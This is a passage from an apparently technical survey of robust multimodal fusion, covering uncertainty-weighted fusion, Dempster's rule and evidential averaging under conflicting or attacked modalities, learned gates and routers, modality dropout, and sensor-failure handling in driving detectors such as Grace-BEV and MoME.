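| Data | Noise variance | Late fusion, 2023 | Quality-aware, 2023 | Late fusion, 2026 | Quality-aware, 2026 |
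|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Depth V2 | 0 | 69.1 | 70.1 | 69.2 | 68.6 |
| | 10 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| SUN RGB-D | 0 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 |
| | 10 | 47.3 | 48.6 | 41.3 | 46.5 |
| Food | 0 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 |
| | 10 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 59.5 | 61.9 |

The gains on food held up the second time, and those on SUN RGB-D were larger. On NYU Depth V2, the 3.6-point gain under heavy noise shrank to less than half a point, with a standard deviation of more than 3 points between runs. Cao and colleagues' method also did no better than late fusion there.

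The original study's largest gain came on MVSA, a collection of social media posts labelled by sentiment. With a noise variance of 5, a model that read only the text scored 69.5%. Adding the second modality lowered the score to 63.5% with late fusion but raised it to 73.9% with quality-aware fusion.

The weights' share of the improvement is less clear. On NYU Depth V2 with a noise variance of 10, the model scored 55.4% with only the training penalty, 55.1% with only the dynamic weights, and 55.8% with both. Either part alone produced nearly all of the gain over late fusion.

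Xu and colleagues argue that confidence should not always control the weights. If one modality's features are much larger than another's, they already dominate the sum, and if two confidences are nearly equal, their difference means little. Their method trains its attention weights to match the ratio of the confidences, but relaxes this requirement in both cases. It scored 58.1% on NYU Depth V2 under heavy noise. A version that applied the requirement equally to every input scored 57.4%, so most of the method's lead over quality-aware fusion must come from something else, such as the way it aligns features during training.

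### Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion

In *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify two problems with earlier methods and demonstrate both on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors speaking sentences with one of six emotions.

The first problem is that the uncertainty estimates can be inaccurate. When Wei and colleagues added noise to the picture, the weights based on feature variance hardly changed until the noise level passed 4. Above a level of 10, the picture was severely corrupted but still had considerable weight.

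The second problem is that ordinary training tends to make a model rely on its modalities unequally, even before any weighting. On CREMA-D, the model relies mainly on the sound, which is easier to learn. Its dependence was 1.6 on sound and 0.4 on the picture, on a scale where the two values add up to 2. Equal weights of 0.5 would therefore give the picture only a fifth of the influence. If noise then lowered the picture's weight to 0.3, its share would fall to about a tenth (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, against 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 for the sound). Wei and colleagues found that reducing the influence of a modality that training had already suppressed could make dynamic fusion worse than static fusion.

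Their remedy has a separate part for each problem:

1. Add random noise of a known strength to an input, and have the encoder produce a mean and a variance for its features. Train a small network to predict the strength of the noise from the variance alone.
2. Remove each modality in turn and measure how far the fused logits move. A larger change means that the model depends more on that modality.
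3. Make each modality's weight proportional to 1/(ρα), where ρ is the square of the predicted noise and α is the dependence.

The first step supplies labels for uncertainty estimation, which usually lacks them, because the strength of the added noise is known. Training uses clean data for the first half and adds the noise in the second. The noise predictor's errors do not alter the encoders, so training it cannot damage the features that the main task needs.

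On clean CREMA-D clips, the two noise estimates are equal, so the weights are 0.8 for the picture and 0.2 for the sound. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding dependence gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for the picture and 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 for the sound, so the two have equal influence. As noise in the picture increases, the picture's weight falls smoothly towards zero.

The next table compares the method with late fusion, quality-aware fusion and LDDU, the strongest earlier method tested. Noise again affects half of the modalities, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

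| Method | CREMA-D, clean | CREMA-D, variance 5 | CREMA-D, variance 10 | MVSA, clean | MVSA, variance 5 | MVSA, variance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 58.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 76.9 | 63.5 | 55.2 |
| Quality-aware fusion | 66.9 | 58.0 | 54.2 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 |
| LDDU | 68.6 | 60.3 | 56.1 | 79.7 | 74.1 | 62.3 |
| Unbiased fusion | 70.0 | 67.5 | 63.0 | 80.8 | 77.9 | 63.6 |

The new method lost only 2.5 points on CREMA-D at the lower noise level, while LDDU lost more than 8. It did about as well against salt noise, which sets scattered pixels to an extreme value, even though the predictor was trained only on Gaussian noise. The method's lead on MVSA nearly disappeared at the higher noise level.

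Wei and colleagues then removed each part in turn, at a noise variance of 5. Without the noise predictor, accuracy fell by 3.3 points on MVSA, 2.9 on CREMA-D and 2.0 on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of clips of everyday actions. Without the correction for dependence, it fell by 2.4, 3.4 and 1.0 points respectively. The correction mattered more than the predictor only on CREMA-D, where the imbalance is large, although Wei and colleagues describe it as the more important part.

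With either part removed, the method still scored at least 64.1% on CREMA-D, well above LDDU's 60.3%. Something else must therefore contribute, possibly the second half of training, which may make the whole model better at handling noisy inputs.

The correction also treats unequal dependence on the modalities as a bias, though it is sometimes justified. In the food data, a model given only the recipe gets 86.5% right, compared with 64.6% for one given only the photograph. It makes sense for a fused model to rely more on the recipe there, and forcing equal influence could make it worse. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a rare kind of example may look uncertain because the model was trained on few like it. Lowering a modality's weight would then discard sound evidence.

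### Weights under unfamiliar noise

Weighting each modality by its uncertainty modestly improves the accuracy of the sarcasm detector by Wang and colleagues. On one of its two test collections, accuracy was 87.8% with the weighting and 86.4% without. On the other, replacing some of the images with noise lowered accuracy only from 95.0% to 94.8%, but a text-only model scored 94.0% on the same collection, so the detector depended little on the images. Replacing some of the text instead lowered accuracy to 82.7%, compared with 76.7% for a rival without uncertainty estimates.

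Meng and Wei (2026), in *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception*, extend noise prediction to missing inputs, which they treat as the most extreme case of noise. They trained their model on inputs with random parts blanked out and compared its learned weights with equal weights. On CREMA-D, the learned weights raised accuracy from 67.7% to 72.6% when half of the sound and a tenth of the picture were blanked out, but equal weights did slightly better (63.7% against 62.9%) when 30% of the sound and 70% of the picture were blanked out. On Kinetics-Sounds, the learned weights were more accurate in all five settings, by 1 to 4 points.

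They then tested the same model on Gaussian noise, which was not in its training data. With a noise variance of 5 in the sound and 2 in the picture, accuracy on CREMA-D was 36.4%, compared with 62.4% when the picture was equally noisy and there was no sound. The weights should prevent noisy sound from lowering accuracy like this. But on Kinetics-Sounds, adding the noisy sound raised accuracy from 35.7% to 47.3%.

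The method failed on CREMA-D even though the noise estimates rose almost perfectly in step with the damage to the features, with rank correlations of 0.97 for sound and 0.96 for the picture. A rank correlation measures only the order of the estimates within one modality, but the weights depend on how large the sound's estimate is compared with the picture's. An unfamiliar kind of noise can distort that comparison while leaving both rankings intact.

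## Combining evidence when modalities conflict

Weighting modalities by confidence gives little protection against one that is confidently wrong. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noisy inputs from misaligned ones. A noisy input usually makes the network uncertain, so a weighting rule can reduce its influence. A misaligned input, such as a depth map of a bedroom paired with a photograph of a bathroom, leads to a confident prediction that contradicts the other modalities. A successful attack often resembles a misaligned input, because the attacker has pushed the network towards a definite wrong answer.

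Evidential fusion is meant to handle both. Each modality's network outputs a degree of belief in every possible answer and explicitly assigns the remainder to uncertainty. A fixed rule then combines these outputs.

### Belief, uncertainty and Dempster's rule

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, built the version that most later work starts from. The network for each modality outputs a number eₖ, zero or more, that represents the evidence for class k. With K classes,

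S = Σ (eₖ + 1), bₖ = eₖ/S, u = K/S

Here bₖ is the belief in class k and u is the uncertainty. The beliefs across all classes and u add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a network finds evidence of 8 for A and none for B. Then S is 10, the belief in A is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2. Minimising the loss during training increases evidence for the right class and pushes evidence for the wrong ones towards zero.

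The uncertainty depends only on the total amount of evidence, not on whether it favours one answer. With three classes, evidence of 40, 1 and 1 gives an uncertainty of 0.07, while 40, 40 and 40 gives 0.02, even though that evidence favours no class over the others.

Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, combines two modalities. If one has beliefs bₖ and uncertainty u, and the other has b′ₖ and u′, the combined values are

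belief in k = (bₖb′ₖ + bₖu′ + b′ₖu) / (1 − C)

uncertainty = uu′ / (1 − C)

The three terms in the first line cover the cases where both modalities support class k, or one supports it and the other is uncertain. The conflict C is the sum of bᵢb′ⱼ over every pair of different classes i and j. The rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − C so that it adds up to 1 again.

If the second modality has no evidence, its uncertainty u′ is 1 and the combined opinion is the same as the first modality's. The rule therefore suits noisy inputs. When Han and colleagues added random noise to half of the inputs, their method kept its accuracy better than other uncertainty-based methods. They did not test inputs that produce confident but wrong predictions.

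### How the rule loses a conflict

Suppose modality 1 is clean and gives 0.8 to class A, the right answer, with 0.2 uncertain. An attacker has changed modality 2, which gives 0.95 to class B with 0.05 uncertain. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so 1 − C is 0.24, and the rule gives

- A: 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.24 = 0.17
- B: 0.95 × 0.2 / 0.24 = 0.79
- uncertain: 0.2 × 0.05 / 0.24 = 0.04

The modalities contradict each other almost completely, yet the combined opinion is less uncertain than either of them alone. The 0.76 was the warning sign, and dividing by 1 − C removed it. However strong the conflict, the combined uncertainty never exceeds the smaller of u and u′, because C is at most (1 − u)(1 − u′), which limits the combined uncertainty to at most uu′/(u + u′ − uu′).

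In this example, the rule gives the same result as adding up the evidence, which totals 8 for A and 38 for B. The modality with more evidence wins, so an attacker who can raise modality 2's evidence further can outweigh any clean modality, much as one extreme logit can outweigh several moderate ones.

The rule can give stranger results when both modalities have zero uncertainty. If one gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "cyclist", and the other gives 0.99 to "car" and 0.01 to "cyclist", the rule returns "cyclist" with a belief of 1. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule for such results in the 1980s. Evidential networks avoid this extreme case because their uncertainty, K/S, never quite reaches zero.

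A simple alternative is to assign the conflict to "don't know" instead of discarding it. In the example, A would then get 0.04, B 0.19 and "don't know" 0.77. The high uncertainty would indicate that something was wrong, but B would still score higher than A.

### Averaging the evidence

*Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (Xu, Si and colleagues, 2024) replaces Dempster's rule with an average of the evidence. In the example, the average is 4 for A and 19 for B, so S is 25. The beliefs are 0.16 and 0.76, and the uncertainty is 0.08, twice what Dempster's rule gave.

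This formula does not raise uncertainty just because modalities conflict, although Xu and colleagues present it as a way to do so. If both modalities had supported B, the average would have been 23 for B and none for A, but S would still be 25 and the uncertainty still 0.08. They prove that adding a more uncertain opinion raises the overall uncertainty and adding a more certain one lowers it, whether or not the opinions agree. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) objects to the assumption that more certain opinions always reduce uncertainty.

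The method measures conflict separately, by multiplying the distance between two modalities' predicted probabilities by how certain both are. This measure is 0.67 in the example and would be close to zero if the modalities agreed. It serves as a training penalty, meant to make the networks agree on normal data, but the fusion rule doesn't use it.

Both rules were tested on normal data and on data with conflicts, created by adding random noise to some inputs and swapping others for inputs from a different class. Papers in this field call each input a "view", which can be a modality but is often one of several sets of measurements taken from the same image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

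| Data | Views | Dempster's rule, normal | Dempster's rule, conflict | Averaging, normal | Averaging, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 2 | 90.6 | 73.4 | 98.5 | 76.5 |
| Human actions (HMDB) | 2 | 65.2 | 47.2 | 90.8 | 70.8 |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 2 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
| Faces (PIE) | 3 | 91.9 | 61.7 | 94.7 | 84.0 |
| Scenes (Scene15) | 3 | 67.7 | 42.3 | 76.2 | 57.0 |
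| Handwritten digits | 6 | 98.5 | 92.8 | 99.4 | 94.4 |

The averaging method scores higher than Dempster's rule in every column, but on the three collections with two views, conflict reduces its accuracy slightly more. It already led on normal data in those collections, and Xu and colleagues attribute that lead to the training penalty. It loses less accuracy than Dempster's rule only on the collections with three or more views. Six collections are too few to be conclusive, but this pattern is what one would expect if a third source is needed to tell which of two conflicting sources is wrong.

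Duan and colleagues put disagreement directly into the weights. Each view's weight is proportional to

exp[(1 − u)(1 − o)]

where u is its uncertainty and o is its average disagreement with the other views, from 0 to 1. If two views agree perfectly, a third contradicts them completely, and all have an uncertainty of 0.1, then o is 0.5 for each of the two and 1 for the third. The weights are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. The odd one out keeps almost a quarter of the weight, but it can't outvote the other two, because each view's support for a class also lies between 0 and 1. With only two views, o is the same for both and can't show which to trust.

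They mismatched views at random in both the training and the test data. As the share of affected examples rose from zero to 60%, their new method's accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 6.8 points, compared with 10.1 for their earlier method and 13 to 16 for four others. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification*, also give more weight to views that agree, but they set part of that weight by comparing each class's average features across views. That part depends on how well a view usually agrees with the others, not on whether the current input is corrupted.

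### Are the uncertainties comparable?

All these rules compare one modality's uncertainty or evidence with another's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, argue that this comparison is often meaningless. Suppose a camera network outputs evidence of 8 for A, and a LiDAR network outputs 24 for B. Their uncertainties are 0.2 and 0.08, so the rules favour B. But the LiDAR network's evidence may be larger only because its scale is three times as large. Training requires each network to favour the right class, but it doesn't require them to use the same scale. In a small experiment, changing only the number of layers in one network changed its uncertainty on identical input.

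Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a rule can weight modalities if it uses only their separate evidence and uncertainties. Two inputs may produce the same evidence and uncertainties but need different weights, because the camera is wrong in one and the LiDAR is wrong in the other. The rule must give both inputs the same weights, so its average extra loss is at least proportional to how much the ideal weights vary among inputs with the same evidence and uncertainties.

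One remedy is a router, a network that takes all the modalities as input and sets their weights. Tests of the router multiplied each view's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99, so they did not measure robustness to deliberate attacks. In two such tests on aerial photographs of land use, the router's accuracy was 64.0% and 65.2%, compared with 57.6% and 54.7% for the averaging rule. The router did best in nine of ten tests across five datasets.

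Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler repairs, which used held-out examples to calibrate each modality's uncertainty or put its evidence on a common scale. On ordinary data, the best of these came within 0.9 points of the router's average accuracy.

The final uncertainty can still be badly wrong. On the face collection, the router's model was about 98% accurate but had a calibration error of 52.5%, because its confidence was far too low. The formula probably contributes to this, since with 68 people to choose from, K/S stays high unless the network finds a great deal of evidence. Total evidence of 8 gives an uncertainty of 0.2 with two classes but 0.89 with 68.

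### When two modalities repeat each other

Dempster's rule assumes that its sources are independent. Suppose a camera assigns 0.8 to A and leaves 0.2 uncertain, while a LiDAR assigns 0.9 to B and leaves 0.1 uncertain. The combined result favours B, by 0.64 to 0.29. If the camera's output is counted twice, as if it came from two independent cameras, the result favours A, by 0.71 to 0.26, even though there is no new evidence.

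Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, correct for this by measuring how much two modalities' evidence differs:

cᵢⱼ = Σₖ |eₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ − eₖ⁽ʲ⁾|

The method divides each cᵢⱼ by the total over all pairs and uses the result to discount what one modality passes to another. Modalities with nearly identical evidence pass each other almost nothing. Adding four copies of existing views to each of four collections lowered the method's accuracy by 3.4 points on average, compared with 33.0 points for the averaging rule.

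The correction could backfire under attack, because the formula doesn't distinguish copied evidence from independent confirmation. Suppose two clean sensors each have evidence of 8 for A, and an attacked one has 38 for B. The clean sensors don't differ, so they pass each other nothing, while the attacked sensor passes half of its belief to each. The method then builds each sensor's corrected opinion from what the *other* sensors pass to it. The corrected opinions of both clean sensors therefore favour B, while the attacked sensor's favours A.

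The complete method also has a network that processes all the modalities together and a learned gate that sets the final weights, and these might repair the damage. Wang, Zuo and colleagues tested the method on copied views and ordinary data, but not on attacks. A safer correction would be based on what the sensors physically share, such as a lens or a power supply, rather than on how similar their outputs are.

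### Cleaning attacked features before fusion

Deliberate attacks do much more damage than random conflict. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, attacked one randomly chosen view of each example, using ten small steps and a maximum change of 8/255. On the face collection, the averaging rule's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 41.6%. Its uncertainty also fell, so a user relying on uncertainty to detect errors would have had no warning.

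Their own method tries to remove the attack from the features before combining anything:

1. Train an evidence network for each view on a mixture of clean and attacked examples, with a penalty when the views' predictions differ. Then freeze these networks.
2. Use the evidence they find in an input to give each feature a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the feature is probably clean.
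3. Multiply the features by their scores to get a clean part, and by one minus their scores to get a suspect part.
4. Pass the suspect part through a small network trained to recover useful information from it, and add the result to the clean part.
5. Reduce the weight of features that still look unreliable, and combine the views with Dempster's rule.

The odd-one-out network drops a whole modality, whereas this method tries to keep the usable part. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. Since this method trains on attacked examples, the fairest comparison is with older methods that do the same. The fourth column gives the best result from four such methods for each collection.

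| Data | Dempster's rule, attacked | Averaging, attacked | Best older method trained on attacks, attacked | New method, attacked | New method, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (PIE) | 17.8 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 89.0 | 97.8 |
| Scenes | 18.2 | 6.7 | 42.7 | 48.7 | 74.4 |
| Leaves | 21.0 | 54.4 | 79.4 | 87.3 | 97.9 |
| Web images (NUS-WIDE) | 15.4 | 16.8 | 28.8 | 29.8 | 46.7 |
| Objects (MSRC) | 72.4 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
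| Clothing (Fashion) | 31.3 | 18.3 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 99.0 |

Averaging does worse than Dempster's rule on scenes and clothing, so a rule that handles random conflict better is not necessarily safer under attack. The new method scores highest throughout, but by a point or less on web images and clothing. The clean scores may also overstate its performance, because Wang, Duan and colleagues used different training lengths for the clean and attacked tests, so the two sets of scores may come from different models.

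Separating the features was essential on two of the three collections used to test the method with parts removed. Without it, accuracy under attack fell from 89.0% to 5.4% on faces and from 87.3% to 11.3% on leaves, but only from 48.7% to 46.1% on scenes. The repair network mattered more than feature separation on scenes, where accuracy fell to 41.6% without it. Removing it lowered accuracy by about 6 points on faces and 3 on leaves, while removing the final reweighting lowered accuracy by little more than a point on any of the three.

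These results are weaker evidence than they first appear, for two reasons. First, the scores are tuned to lie close to either 0 or 1, which makes the mask nearly binary. This can give a step-by-step attack little indication of which way to move, so a more thorough attack might do better than the ten-step one used here. Second, the views are mostly different descriptions of a single image. The three views of a face, for instance, are its pixel brightnesses and two summaries of its texture. An attacker who altered the photograph would change all three, whereas the test changed one and left the others clean. The test fairly assesses fusion under a single-source attack, but it doesn't show whether someone could carry out that attack on a real system.

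### Credibility that depends on context

Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits*, judge a modality by comparing the fused answer with the answer that the other modalities make likely. Each modality first makes its own prediction. A probabilistic circuit then models how these predictions and the right answer tend to occur together. The circuit is a network of sums and products, arranged so that a computer can calculate exact probabilities from it, including the probability of each answer when one modality is left out. The credibility of modality i is

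D( P(Y | all modalities, z) ‖ P(Y | all except i, z) )

where Y is the answer and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The context z is a summary of all the inputs, and a small network uses it to set the weights inside the circuit. An older version has no context and uses the same weights for every input.

This formula measures influence, so an attacked modality can receive high credibility. Suppose the clean modality alone gives answer A a probability of 0.9, and the attacked one alone gives answer B a probability of 0.95. If the fused answer is B with probability 0.8, leaving out the attacked modality changes the output by 1.36, while leaving out the clean one changes it by only 0.14, so the attacked modality gets 91% of the credibility. If the fused answer is A with probability 0.85, the clean modality gets 99%. Credibility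 therefore identifies the clean modality only if the circuit has already learned from the context which modality to rely on.

To test this, Tenali and colleagues paired images of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones. In training, they replaced 70% of the images of 1, 5 and 8, and 70% of the recordings of 0, 6 and 7, with examples of other digits. In the test, they replaced all of them. The circuit without context was right 70.1% of the time, and the one with context was right 99.0% of the time. On indoor scenes with colour images and depth maps, the circuit without context scored 49.1% and the one with context scored 64.2%.

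Another test was whether the clean modality received more credibility than the corrupted one. The version without context often gave the images less credibility when the audio was corrupted. On the indoor scenes, it had trouble identifying corrupted colour images. It tended to treat one modality as reliable regardless of the input. The version with context was more accurate and more consistent across modalities, though it also made more mistakes as corruption increased.

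But the digit test contains a shortcut. If the image shows a 2 and the recording is of a 5, the answer must be 5, because the test never corrupts either input when the true digit is 2. A model can learn such rules without learning to recognise a bad input. This may explain why, when Tenali and colleagues trained all the parts together, accuracy with context rose slightly as they corrupted more of the test, from 99.2% to 99.6%. They acknowledge that their corruptions are artificial and tied to particular classes, and that real sensor failures may be less regular. An attacker would have no reason to follow the pattern. The context network also needs every modality, so this version can't handle a sensor that has failed completely, whereas the circuit without context could leave that sensor out.

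## Learned gates and routing between sensors

Many fusion systems use a small network inside the model to set the weight given to each sensor, rather than an uncertainty estimate or a fixed rule for combining evidence. Training adjusts this network to reduce the task loss, the loss on the final answer. If giving a foggy camera less weight improves detection, the network should learn to do so, but only if the training data include bad inputs and the rest of the model can produce a good answer without the camera.

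### Gates, attention and routers

A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a feature. *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (2017) describes an early version for combining modalities. In a simple gate for two modalities with features h₁ and h₂,

g = sigmoid(W[h₁, h₂])

h = g·h₁ + (1 − g)·h₂

W holds the learned weights, and the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate g depends on the features, so it changes from input to input. Like the weighted branches of the odd-one-out defence, a gate reduces a corrupted modality's influence but sets no upper limit on it.

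Attention, the main operation in transformers, assigns weights to many pieces of input at once, such as image patches or short stretches of sound. For each piece, the model computes a list of numbers called a key and compares it with another list, the query. Pieces whose keys match the query more closely get more weight.

A router chooses between experts, which are branches of the network that process the input in different ways. It can pick one expert or mix the outputs of several.

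Learned gates sometimes work as intended. When *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) removed the video from a sentiment model's input, the gates on the video features closed and those on the audio features opened, without being trained specifically to do this. But a missing video is an easy case because its features look nothing like normal ones.

On ordinary data, learned gates may add little. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) compared a learned gate with fixed weights and equal weights, and accuracy differed by at most 1.45 percentage points. Fixed weights did slightly better on the dataset where one modality dominated most, possibly because the learned gate gave that modality too much weight. Meng and Wei describe the same tendency in attention and routing.

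The task loss is also an indirect training signal. It rises when a detector misses a pedestrian, but it does not show which part of the image was covered in rain. *RAF* (2026), a system for driving in bad weather, therefore trains a map of the camera's reliability directly.

### Modality dropout and the need for a fallback

A router can't help if none of its experts works without the failed sensor. *MuteBench* (2026) compared six fusion designs on nine datasets with some modalities missing. The mixture-of-experts models, which use routers, lost the most performance in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and missing rate.

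Modality dropout is the usual way to train a model to fall back on its remaining modalities when one is missing. *ModDrop* (2015), an early version for gesture recognition, sets each modality to zero with a chosen probability during training. Ideally, the model would train on every combination of available modalities, and random removal gives it a sample of them. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists zeros, a special mask token and a learned placeholder as ways to represent a missing input.

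Dropout can reduce accuracy when every input is present, because the same network has to handle both complete and incomplete inputs. Trained without dropout, *AffectVerse* (2026), a model for recognising emotions, lost 5.12 points when a modality was missing. A dropout rate of 0.15 reduced that loss by 63% but lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.57 points. A rate of 0.30 reduced the loss to 0.66 points but lowered the score on complete inputs by 1.95 points.

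Dropout does not always reduce accuracy on complete inputs. In *PULSE* (2026), a model recognised daily activities from motion capture, muscle signals and eye tracking. Its accuracy on complete inputs was 49.9% with a dropout rate of 0.3 and 48.3% without dropout, a difference that could be due to chance. When motion capture was missing, dropout raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

*CoLA* (2024), which finds the most noticeable object in a scene, tries to avoid this drawback by adding dropout and extra parameters in a second stage of training. The extra parameters have almost no effect at first, so the model starts that stage with its original ability intact.

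### Grace-BEV step by step

Grace-BEV is an addition to existing camera-LiDAR detectors that merge their features on a bird's-eye grid. To place a camera feature on the grid, a detector has to know how far away it is. If LiDAR helps to supply that distance, a LiDAR failure can also spoil the camera features. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, which introduces Grace-BEV, therefore gives the camera two branches:

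1. Branch A uses LiDAR to help place the camera features on the grid. Branch B places them using the images alone.
2. A router computes the average and the maximum of each LiDAR feature over the whole grid. A small network converts these statistics into a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1.
3. The system mixes the two camera branches as α·A + (1 − α)·B.
4. It joins the result to the LiDAR features, and an element-wise gate computes a separate multiplier for every feature at every position on the grid. The gated features go to the part of the network that detects objects.

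Setting α to zero removes LiDAR's influence on the camera features, but the LiDAR features still enter at step 4, so the gate must also suppress them. The router takes only LiDAR features as input, so it cannot directly detect glare in the camera image, and only the gate can respond to it.

Training has three phases. The first trains branch B without LiDAR, starting from an existing camera-only detector. The second freezes the feature extractors and trains the router and gate, using both sensors half the time, only the cameras a quarter of the time, and only LiDAR the other quarter. The third trains everything together, with the same sensor dropout and a much lower learning rate.

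The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on a scale from 0 to 100 for three detectors, each with and without Grace-BEV.

| Detector | Clean, without | Clean, with | LiDAR lost, without | LiDAR lost, with | Cameras lost, without | Cameras lost, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-AD | 68.1 | 69.2 | 0.0 | 34.7 | 57.3 | 65.7 |
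| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 59.2 | 64.2 |

When LiDAR fails, the detectors find practically nothing without Grace-BEV, even though all their cameras still work. Adding Grace-BEV raises their scores to as much as 34.7 and improves clean scores by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The camera-only detector from the first phase scores 32.6, so Grace-BEV does about as well as switching to the cameras alone whenever LiDAR failed. It adds 1.2 million parameters and almost no delay.

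Modality dropout alone did much worse, raising BEVFusion-MIT's score without LiDAR from 0.0 to 12.1 but lowering its clean score from 66.9 to 56.1. Adding only the gate raised the score without LiDAR to 15.5, while adding only the router and its two branches raised it to 28.5.

In the reverse test, the full design was trained without any examples of LiDAR failure. It scored 67.8 on clean inputs and 5.2 without LiDAR. A good camera branch is therefore not enough if the router, gate and detection layers were never trained to rely on it. Skipping the first phase lowered the score without LiDAR to 2.1, but that model also scored only 23.4 on clean inputs, so it may have had too little training.

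### Does the router choose well?

To test the router, the same study replaced α with other values in the finished BEVFusion-MIT model. The average in the table covers five kinds of failure: fewer LiDAR beams, no LiDAR, a narrowed LiDAR view, missing LiDAR points on objects, and no cameras.

| How α is set | LiDAR lost | Fewer beams | Cameras lost | Average of five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
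| Always branch A (α = 1) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 61.2 | 19.4 |
| Always branch B (α = 0) | 31.6 | 32.6 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 24.1 | 25.6 | 51.6 | 35.5 |
| Random | 22.8 | 24.3 | 50.7 | 34.5 |
| Density of LiDAR points | 29.4 | 45.3 | 59.4 | 45.1 |
| Learned router | 32.8 | 46.9 | 63.6 | 48.9 |

The learned router does best in every test, but a simple rule based on LiDAR point density comes within 4 points of it on average. The learned router also has an advantage in this comparison, because the rest of the network was trained alongside it.

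The router's score under complete LiDAR failure is hard to explain. The router's average α falls from 0.81 on clean inputs to about 0.49 in this case. With no LiDAR points, the router should get the same input in every scene and therefore produce the same α. A constant α of 0.49 should score about the same as the equal mix, yet the router scores 32.8 and the equal mix 24.1. Until someone explains this gap, the benefit of learned routing under complete LiDAR loss is uncertain.

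The study states that α is not "a calibrated estimate of LiDAR sensor reliability", because training sets it to whatever mixture helps detection. A value of 0.49 does not mean a 49% chance that the LiDAR is working. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* notes more broadly that adaptive fusion can hide a sensor's deterioration without identifying the faulty sensor, so a car still needs separate fault diagnosis.

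Grace-BEV also uses one α for the whole scene, even if LiDAR has failed in only one direction, and it needs at least one sensor to still be useful. In the most severe simulated snow, which corrupts both the images and the LiDAR points, no detector scored above 2.6, with or without Grace-BEV.

### Choosing a decoder for each object

A distant pedestrian may return only a few laser points while a nearby car returns hundreds, so the best sensor can differ between objects in the same scene. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoME, which chooses sensors separately for each possible object.

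MoME starts with a set of object queries, each a candidate object with a rough position. It has three decoders for turning queries into detections, one using camera features, one using LiDAR features and one using both. A router chooses one decoder for each query, based on a small window of features around the query's position in each modality.

Park and colleagues train MoME's router without using the task loss. They first train the three decoders on complete inputs and freeze them. They then remove the camera data, the LiDAR data or neither, with equal probability, and train the router to pick the decoder that matches the remaining inputs. As with the odd-one-out network, the labels require no manual annotation.

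Running all three decoders without a router and keeping the most confident detection scored 33.4 on clean inputs, compared with 70.3 for a single joint decoder, because the decoders' confidences were not on a common scale.

In clean scenes, MoME's router sends 94% of queries to the joint decoder and 6% to the camera decoder. When LiDAR fails, it sends 92% to the camera decoder, and when the cameras fail, it sends all queries to the LiDAR decoder. If LiDAR covers only the 120 degrees ahead, 62% go to the camera decoder. In fog, 99% still go to the joint decoder, possibly because the only sensor failures in the router's training were complete ones. Routing therefore can't account for much of MoME's performance in fog.

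The router in *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) has the same three choices for each query, but it also receives a summary of driving conditions across the whole scene. During training, the system learns to match this summary to a written description of the scene, which covers things like weather and time of day. It doesn't need a description after training.

The scene summary adds little on clean data. SARFusion scored 70.8 with only the evidence around each object and 71.1 with the summary as well. Training the summary without the written descriptions gave 69.6, lower than with no summary. Training order mattered more, since training everything at once gave only 65.7. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a router trained too early makes unstable choices between branches that can't yet detect objects reliably.

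The next table compares the three systems. Park and colleagues built on CMT, a single-decoder model, and both they and Zhao and colleagues used it for comparison. A dash means the study gave no comparable score.

| System | Clean | LiDAR lost | LiDAR limited to 120° | Cameras lost | Fog | Snow | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace-BEV on BEVFusion-AD | 69.2 | 34.7 | 42.1 | 65.7 | – | – | – |
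| CMT, tested by Park and colleagues | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 63.6 |
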